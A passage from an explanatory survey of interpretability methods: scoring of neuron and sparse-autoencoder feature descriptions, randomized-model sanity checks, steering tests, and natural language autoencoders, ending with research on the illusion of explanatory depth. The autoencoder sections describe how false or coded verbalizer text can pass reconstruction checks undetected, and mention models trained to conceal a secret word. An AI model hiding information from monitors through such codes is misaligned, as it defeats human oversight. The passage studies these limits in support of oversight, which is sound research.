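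On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). In the test sentences, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active at "Wednesday" but not at "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The simulation score misses many false alarms because only five of the ten passages behind each score were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only at "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the score reveals the error is

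$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this is weaker evidence against the score than the same result would be across a wider range.

The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron in the way its description implies. Given "The year after 2000 is", a model should answer 2001, and given "The year after 2023 is", it should answer 2024. The researchers record the neuron's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model is processing the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, the test requires that

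$$\text{output}\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \text{output}\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here *M* is the model, *b* is the prompt it is processing, *s* is the prompt that supplies the activation, and *a* is the neuron. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the two sides match.

Huang and colleagues mostly swapped many neurons at once, since a single neuron may have little effect alone. They grouped descriptions under broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and picked the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions for each concept. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as the same number of neurons chosen at random. Only the neurons for numbers had more effect than the random ones.

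But this may be due more to the descriptions than to the idea of learning from activations. The researchers also ranked neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts, without using any description. The highest-ranked neurons had much larger effects than the others, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Knowing accurately when neurons were active did help to find the ones that mattered, but the descriptions were too inaccurate to provide that knowledge. Even so, it took hundreds of neurons to produce these effects, and the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. The results therefore give little support for inferring a neuron's role from its description.

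### Good descriptions of an untrained model

Features from sparse autoencoders get better description scores than neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good scores are evidence that a model has learned anything. Before training, a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, has random weights and outputs gibberish.

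They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model. In two of these versions, they replaced trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. One of the two kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to predict their activity in a fuzzing test. The table shows the results for the largest model.

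| Version of the model | Embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Partly randomized | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Random | Random | Similar to trained |
| Control | New random numbers at every token | Trained | Near chance |

A random network can have describable features because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. The word "stop" always enters the fully randomized network as the same list of numbers, which the random weights then transform. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "stop" even though the network has learned nothing about the word. The description "the word 'stop'" is then true and predicts the feature's activations well. In the control, the same word enters as a different list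 each time, so the autoencoder has no such regularity to find, even though most of the weights come from the trained model.

Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this idea. Suppose the activations *x* are a combination *Dz* of a few active features, where *z* lists how active each feature is and *D* contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

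The directions have changed, but the list *z* has not, so the same features are still there for an autoencoder to find. Their small experiments also suggest that random networks can make such structure more pronounced, but they do not show which effect matters more in the language models.

The experiment does not show that autoencoders find the same things in trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

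$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active only at "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active at eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is rough. For example, the "don't stop" feature would have an entropy of 0 because it is active only at "stop", even though it also depends on the word before.

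The scores were also less similar in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier research in which description scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and another study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomized copy of the model and developing measures of how abstract the features are. A dictionary's average score is no evidence of learned computation if it is no higher than the random copy's. A higher average is some evidence, but it does not identify which features the model learned to use.

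In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This version had a description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. It did as well as they did on a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

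This suggests that some intervention tests cannot separate good dictionaries from bad ones either, but "close to random" was a loose restriction. The directions needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so a direction *d* could be as different from its starting point *r* as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. The editing test also swaps a selected set of features together, so it says little about whether any one of them does what its description suggests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations and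 not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Units of the data or units of the model

A more general objection is that features found from activations alone may reflect patterns in the data that the model never uses. An autoencoder learns to copy the activations with few active features, regardless of what later layers do with them.

For example, suppose a model processes images of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so the natural units are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for each image. An autoencoder rewarded for keeping few features active can score better with one feature for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. A reader given the description "blue squares" for one of these features could predict its activations without error. But no later part of the model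 uses blue squares as a unit. Switching the feature off to make the model ignore blue squares would remove information about both colour and shape, and the description would not be enough to predict what the model would do without it.

One reply is that researchers can take the rest of the model into account when they look for features. They can train an autoencoder to preserve the model's final output instead of just the activations at one layer, or to predict a layer's output from its input. They can also try to decompose the weights directly. These methods address the cause of the problem, but it is unclear whether any of them removes it entirely.

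Another reply is that knowing the model's computation would not be enough either. The same weights could sort harmless messages from dangerous ones, or apples from pears, depending on what the inputs represent. To judge whether the model is safe, an overseer also has to know what its parts respond to in the world. Descriptions of when features are active supply some of that knowledge, even if they leave out what the features do.

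The objection also doesn't show how often features fail to match the model's own units, only that they can. Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of changing a trained autoencoder's features were easier to describe than the effects of changing a random autoencoder's features. This suggests that at least some of the trained features are units that the model uses, or close to them.

### Describing what a feature causes

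*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) calls simulation scoring "entirely correlational" and contrasts it with tests that intervene on the model. Most such tests use steering, which means raising a feature's activation while the model writes and looking at how the text changes.

Paulo and colleagues turned this into an intervention score. A model writes one text normally and another with the feature steered. A second language model then estimates how probable the description *z* is after reading each text:

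$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the steered text makes the description twice as probable on average, *S* is about 0.7. Strong steering can make almost any feature look easy to describe, because the model may start repeating a single word. The researchers therefore compare features only at the same steering strength, which they measure by how much it changes the model's next-token predictions.

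One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation. The inputs that activate it are hard to describe, and its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. But its effect is easy to describe. Across features, fuzzing scores (for descriptions of inputs) and intervention scores (for descriptions of effects) had a slight negative correlation, so features with easily described inputs tended to have effects that were a little harder to describe. But each feature had separate descriptions for its inputs and its effects, so this result does not show how well a description of the inputs predicts the effects.

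Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested that directly. They compared ordinary descriptions, based on the passages where a feature is most active, with two kinds based on outputs. One uses the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes when multiplied by the model's output weights. The other uses the tokens whose scores change most when they raise the feature's activation. For each description, they gave a language model three sets of texts, one generated while steering the described feature and two while steering random other features. The language model had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

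For one group of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a judge picked the right set 49% of the time using ordinary descriptions, and 57% and 55% of the time using the two output-based kinds. A judge could get 49% right by recognizing the correct set for about a quarter of the features and guessing for the rest, so knowing when a feature is active helps only a little in predicting its effects. The output-based descriptions were generally worse at predicting inputs. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best, reaching about 66% on the steering test.

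It is useful to know both when a feature is active and what it promotes. For example, one feature is active mostly in sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together these facts suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 46, the output-based description was more general or covered a different aspect of the feature. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so these figures may not be typical of all features.

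Other researchers have since adopted this approach. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, scores each description both on the inputs that activate the feature and on the text the model writes when the feature is steered.

### Do well-described features have predictable effects?

Puri and colleagues included a steering test, which they call faithfulness, alongside their tests of purity and clarity. They change a feature's activation by several different amounts and count how often the described concept appears in the model's text:

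$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

Here *R*₀ is the share of texts that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any other setting. If steering raises the share from 10% to 25%, faithfulness is 0.17, which was also the average for features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Those features had an average purity of 0.69. Neurons in that layer had a purity of 0.61 but a faithfulness of only 0.01. Features were much more faithful than neurons, but steering them usually did not make the described concept much more common.

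Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many features mainly detect something in the input while others mainly affect the output. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of tokens on the list. Few features in Gemma 2 scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers, and output scores were high in the late ones.

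One feature is active at the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with this feature had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a...", and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Another feature promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

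Features with good descriptions may still often have predictable effects. The input score measures whether two lists of tokens overlap, not whether anyone can describe when the feature is active. The "primary" feature also had an effect that makes sense, since the model wrote "school" as if it had just read "primary". Similarly, steering a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses". A test that looks for the described concept in the output would count such features as failures. It would also fail the full-stop neuron if that neuron's effect was to capitalize the next word, because steering it would not produce more full stops. Puri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: their measure misses components that suppress a concept. Low faithfulness can therefore mean that a feature does little, or that it does something other than produce more of what activates it.

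Output scores are useful for steering a model. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective as in the published results for the AxBench benchmark. But in their own repeat of the experiment, the best filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07.

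Steering tests can also overstate a feature's role, because they often push features far beyond their normal range. To calculate output scores, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the most active feature. A feature may produce a word at that strength but have little effect on it at normal strength. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), by contrast, 2.7% of the features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in a later layer did not respond within the tested range, even though the researchers had already discarded features with almost no effect on the output.

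Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They succeeded in some cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They point out that researchers rely on steering to check descriptions that come from activations alone. If steering fails, the description may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong strength or layer. Switching a feature off in text where it is normally active doesn't require choosing a strength. It also tests more directly whether the model would still carry on with a task without the "don't stop" feature, which is what an overseer needs to know.

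## Can a false description still predict activations?

The descriptions of neurons and features covered so far were written first and then tested on how well they predicted activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes prediction the training goal. It consists of two language models. One writes a text about some activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA can rebuild activations well from text that is mostly false, so a description doesn't have to be true to predict activations well.

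A feature description covers one feature across many inputs, while an NLA's text covers all the activations in one layer at one token.

### From activations to text and back

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, one of its layers produces a list of activations, *x*. The first half of the NLA, the verbalizer, is a copy of the same model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to write a description. The researchers replace the token's embedding with a scaled version of *x*. The verbalizer then writes a text, *z*, of four or five short passages.

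The second half, the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that *x* came from. It receives *z* but not the couplet, and a final linear step turns its activations into an estimate of *x*.

For the couplet, the text mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. It also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses that phrase to show that NLAs invent details.

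A fresh copy of the model has never received activations in place of a token and writes nonsense about them, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Then they train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Claude never sees the activations, so its guesses are mostly descriptions of the passage.

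After the warm start, each training step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes texts about a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activations from each text.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small errors.
4. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the real activations.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, the text from some NLAs became garbled even as their reconstructions improved.

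The loss that training reduces is the average squared distance between the real activations and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *x̄* is the average of *x* over many tokens:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

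An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activations, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If always predicting the average produces an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### How often the text is true

Neither formula refers to what the text means. To find out how often the text is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the passage. Claims about themes, such as that a passage is about the records of a Korean dynasty, were true 64% of the time. Claims that named a person, place or other entity were true 28% of the time, and claims about specific details, such as quotations, 24% of the time. Most of the false claims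 were related to the passage. For example, one named a particular chronicle of the dynasty that the passage never mentioned.

These rates stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions kept improving. They also cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the passage. Claims about what the model plans or believes are much harder to check, and how often they are true is unknown. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method, reports in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* that the outputs were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text.

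Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that we should expect low accuracy from this kind of training, because a text can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without describing it correctly. They compare this to a witness whose description is good enough for the police to pick a suspect out of a lineup. The successful identification is not evidence that the witness is right about what the suspect did.

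### An NLA that started from false statements

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B that shows how far reconstruction quality and truthfulness can diverge. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start texts false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged claims about 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

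| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but more than 99% of the second NLA's claims were still false. Training also made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate than they had been after the warm start.

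The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a few true details contain most of the information. Claude had difficulty getting everything wrong. Given a notice for a workshop on Latin American textile art that broke off at the word "wheat", it placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages but quoted the last word correctly. The finished NLA similarly described a passage about exercise equipment as being about a book, but correctly reported that the passage ended with the fragment "exer".

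The last token matters because activations at a token depend heavily on the token itself. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, deleting the final paragraph of an NLA's text, which is about the last token, did far more damage than deleting the other two paragraphs. When the researchers behind the false-start experiment trained an NLA with only that paragraph in its warm start, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for their NLA. But *NLA Thought Anchors*, which studied activations from a model answering questions, found that the first sentence of the NLA's text mattered most.

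Getting the general topic right also helps a false description predict activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took texts from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The change clearly affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the test is insensitive, so the real share is probably higher. Rewording the texts did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The reconstructor seems to depend much more on the gist of a passage than on its particular facts.

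The other suggested reason is that the false claims form a code. A weather forecaster who always announces sun before rain and rain before sun is always wrong, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can use the forecasts perfectly well. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a code. Let AV be the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, and let *σ* be a rule that swaps each possible text for another, so that no two texts become the same. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

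$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$$

The estimates are exactly the same as before, and so is the FVE, even if every sentence is now false.

Codes of this kind develop in small artificial settings. Dingeto trained NLAs on simple stories made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A second reconstructor, which had not been trained with that verbalizer, benefited much less from the false wording but could still use the true claims.

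The evidence for codes in larger NLAs is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' texts, shuffled the order of the points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But a code can also lie in the claims themselves, as the forecaster's does, and translating "rain" into French doesn't change the claim. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from an NLA for Google's Gemma to compare texts from Qwen's NLA with short accounts of a conversation, and it did no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor. On texts from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage. Both NLAs had ordinary warm starts, so this doesn't settle whether the false-start NLA used a code. The importance of the last token and the gist could explain most of that NLA's success without a code.

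The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even its ordinary NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, although the two studies used different judges and instructions. Larger models may well produce more accurate texts, but the FVE would not show this. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only about 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the experiment.

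### What training does reward

Training does remove some kinds of bad text. In another part of the same experiment, the researchers ended every warm-start text with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The NLA stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, which should have been harder to remove. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the texts mentioned the city. This is good evidence that an NLA won't simply repeat whatever attitudes its warm start contained. The texts have a length limit, so training favors replacing words that don't help the reconstructor with words that do. But a false claim can also help the reconstructor, in which case it may survive training.

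Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Losing a false claim hurt more if the claim was related to the passage. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Repetition is a more practical guide, since claims that appeared in the texts for several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic advises reading NLA texts for recurring themes and checking the findings by other methods.

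The strongest evidence comes from interventions. In the text about the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the two estimates. They then added it to the model's real activations at the line break:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

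Here *α* sets the strength of the change. When *α* was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a "mouse" direction might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. But the result was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

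Both experiments are interventions, so they show that some of the words in the text correspond to something the model uses. Other parts of the text can still be false, like the invented white jacket that remained in the edited text about the couplet. Šekrst and Geld add that even a successful edit doesn't show what kind of state it changed. The model might have had a belief about rewards, or it might only have represented the instructions it was given.

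NLA texts can also contain information that is hard to get in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA texts about a passage than from the passage itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), the method recovered the secret word that most of the test models had learned to conceal. Anthropic has used NLAs to find leads in audits of its own models.

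But longer training doesn't reliably make the texts more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, and then some fell while the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims directly for the last 50 steps made the texts more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

### Would a person be fooled?

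The false-start experiment shows that a machine predictor can do well with a description that is almost entirely false if it has trained on descriptions of that kind. Its success is evidence that the text contains information about the activations, but not that any particular sentence is true. The simulators that score feature descriptions are less likely to share a code with the explainer because the two don't train together. Some risk may remain, since OpenAI used GPT-4 in both roles, and two copies of one model could share associations that people don't have.

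A person who took a coded description at face value would make bad predictions, and the test would expose the description. To predict well from it, they would need practice with feedback, like the listener who learns to reverse the weather forecast, and by then they would know not to take it literally. People who can see the original passage also have an advantage over the reconstructor, because they can notice that the passage has nothing to do with Portuguese fishing villages.

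A mixture of true and false claims is more dangerous. Denamganaï tested whether readers could separate the two, using language models in place of people. The test used about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen and Gemma. For each conversation, one language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions that changed one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another read the NLA's text and chose the account that the text supported. Compared with a reader given the text for a different conversation, this reader achieved 12% of the possible improvement for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. A reader given the conversation itself achieved at least 92%. Readers did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the NLA texts were accurate enough to identify a conversation but rarely got its details right.

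A feature description could easily mislead people in the same way. Suppose someone described the "don't stop" feature as "the word 'stop' after a negated verb, when the model is about to ignore an instruction". The first half is enough to predict the activations, so a reader could get a perfect score even if the second half were false. The high score might then make the reader more confident in both halves. Repeating the test without the second half would show that it had added nothing to the predictions, but finding out whether it was true would require an intervention.

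## Why do people overrate their understanding of how things work?

People overrate their understanding of everyday things. They typically rate their knowledge of how a zipper or a lock works fairly high, then lower the rating after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It also affects people who read explanations of an AI model. In one experiment, participants' confidence did not fall significantly when they had to predict the model's output, but it did when they saw how badly they had done.

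### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a can opener and a zipper, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. For a hand-operated air pump, the question might be how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

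The lower ratings were probably closer to the truth. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. They often don't notice the gaps until they try to explain the device.

To find out whether this was ordinary overconfidence, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the test with facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as how to cook pasta, and stories such as the plots of films. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. People seem to be much better at judging whether they know a country's capital than whether they know how a lock works.

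The illusion extends beyond machines to tides and rainbows, and later researchers also found it for voting and mental disorders. Children have it. Experts do too, which distinguishes it from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it.

### Naming a part and knowing how it works

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. Of these, confusing labels with mechanisms matters most for neural networks. Most complex things have parts that are made of smaller parts. Someone who can name the main parts of a bicycle, such as the pedals, chain and wheels, tends to assume that they know how the whole thing works, even if they know little about how the parts interact.

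People overrate their understanding for three other reasons. They overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, so a vague mental picture of a bicycle feels like knowledge of one. They don't know what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how far their own falls short. And they hear many explanations but rarely have to give one.

Gaviria and Corredor later proposed social desirability as another cause. They found that people overrate their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, and consider inflation more desirable to know about. Rozenblit and Keil had doubted that social desirability played a part. If it does, interpretability researchers may be especially prone to the illusion, because understanding models is their job.

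It is easy to mistake a feature's label for an explanation of its mechanism. The label "the word 'stop' after a negated verb" describes when a part of a language model is active, but not how earlier layers detect the negation or what later layers do with the result. Similarly, if features labelled "rhyme", "rabbit" and "end of line" are all active at the end of a line of verse, a reader can easily feel that they know how the model writes the next line, although they have only learned the names of three parts.

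The other causes could apply to features too. Researchers usually read a description next to passages with the active words highlighted, and a pattern that seems obvious on the screen may be hard to apply to a new sentence. Nobody has settled what a complete explanation of a feature would include. Language models now make most of the predictions about where a feature will be active, so researchers get little practice.

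The illusion may be weaker for features than for bicycles. People have used bicycles and zippers for years and may mistake familiarity for knowledge, but nobody is that familiar with the features of GPT-4. Researchers also know that a language model wrote the descriptions and that many of them are poor. And the descriptions just state when a feature is active, so a reader who uses one only to predict activations has not confused a label with a mechanism.

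### What the drop in ratings measures

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the original instructions caused part of the effect. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they understood each object, and someone who knows very well what a zipper is for and how to use it could reasonably give a high rating. After having to write out the mechanism step by step, that person would realize that the question was about how the zipper works and give a lower rating. They would then have answered two different questions, so the drop would not show that the first rating was too high.

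To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 undergraduates a list of 15 objects. Some students got the original instructions, and others got more specific ones, which asked them to rate how deeply they understood each object's physical and mechanical workings. All of them then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. Across both objects, ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations less with the more specific instructions. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

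This is good evidence that the wording matters, but two objects are too few to show how much of the illusion comes from the wording in general. The experiment also tested whether people know more than their explanations suggest. Before explaining each object, some students compared it with similar ones, which should have helped them recall how it works. Their explanations were still shallow, and their ratings dropped further than those of the other students, mainly for the zipper.

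*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* treats the same confusion as a cause of overconfidence rather than a flaw in the experiment. When asked a hard question about how a device works, people may answer an easier one about how to use it, without noticing the switch. Everyday English encourages this. Someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" but want to know only which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work.

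The confusion causes trouble for oversight on either interpretation. If an investigator reports that they understand a feature related to deception, meaning that they know when it is active, a colleague may think the investigator knows what would happen if someone switched it off. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's result suggests a simple precaution: ask about the mechanism from the start, with "Do you know what the model would do without this feature?" rather than "Do you understand this feature?"

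*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports that people who explained in detail how a policy worked became less confident that they understood it and more moderate in their opinions. Listing reasons for an opinion had neither effect. A researcher who defends a feature's description by pointing to passages that fit it is also listing reasons. This may leave them as confident as before, because it doesn't require them to work out what the feature does.

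Explaining one thing can also make people less confident that they understand others. Meyers and colleagues reported this effect in 2023. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later thesis by Meyers, examines in six preregistered experiments whether explaining how a zipper works, for example, makes people lower their ratings of how well they understand something unrelated, such as how snow forms. In another preregistered experiment, ratings fell further for things people had not explained than for things they had. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence after a difficult task, and people may overcorrect. A researcher who fails to explain one feature might doubt their understanding of many others, including some they understand well.

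### Explanations from a chatbot

Language models write most feature descriptions, so it matters whether people judge their understanding differently when an explanation comes from a machine. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested this with 102 university students, who predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group asked the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same answers without the chatbot, and a third group received nothing.

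The gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than students who had read the same texts directly. Since the texts were identical, the difference must have come from how the students received them. They may have read the chatbot's answers less carefully, or felt that they knew whatever the chatbot could tell them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this feeling can arise with search engines and AI systems. But the study had only 102 students in three groups, so the result needs repeating.

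If this holds up, interpretability researchers should be careful when using chatbots. A researcher who asks a chatbot what a feature does may end up more confident but less able to explain it than a colleague who reads the same description in a table.

### Predicting a lending model

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI model produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model estimated each applicant's risk of missing a loan payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees based on seven details about each applicant, including credit history and number of dependents.

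A method called SHAP explained each estimate by dividing it among these details:

$$\text{estimated risk} = 32\% + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_7$$

Here 32% is the share of all applicants in the data who had missed payments, and each *φ* is the number of percentage points that one detail adds or subtracts. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 points. The seven contributions always add up correctly for that applicant, but the same detail can have a different effect for another because the details interact. Someone could therefore understand every explanation and still not know how the model would treat a new applicant.

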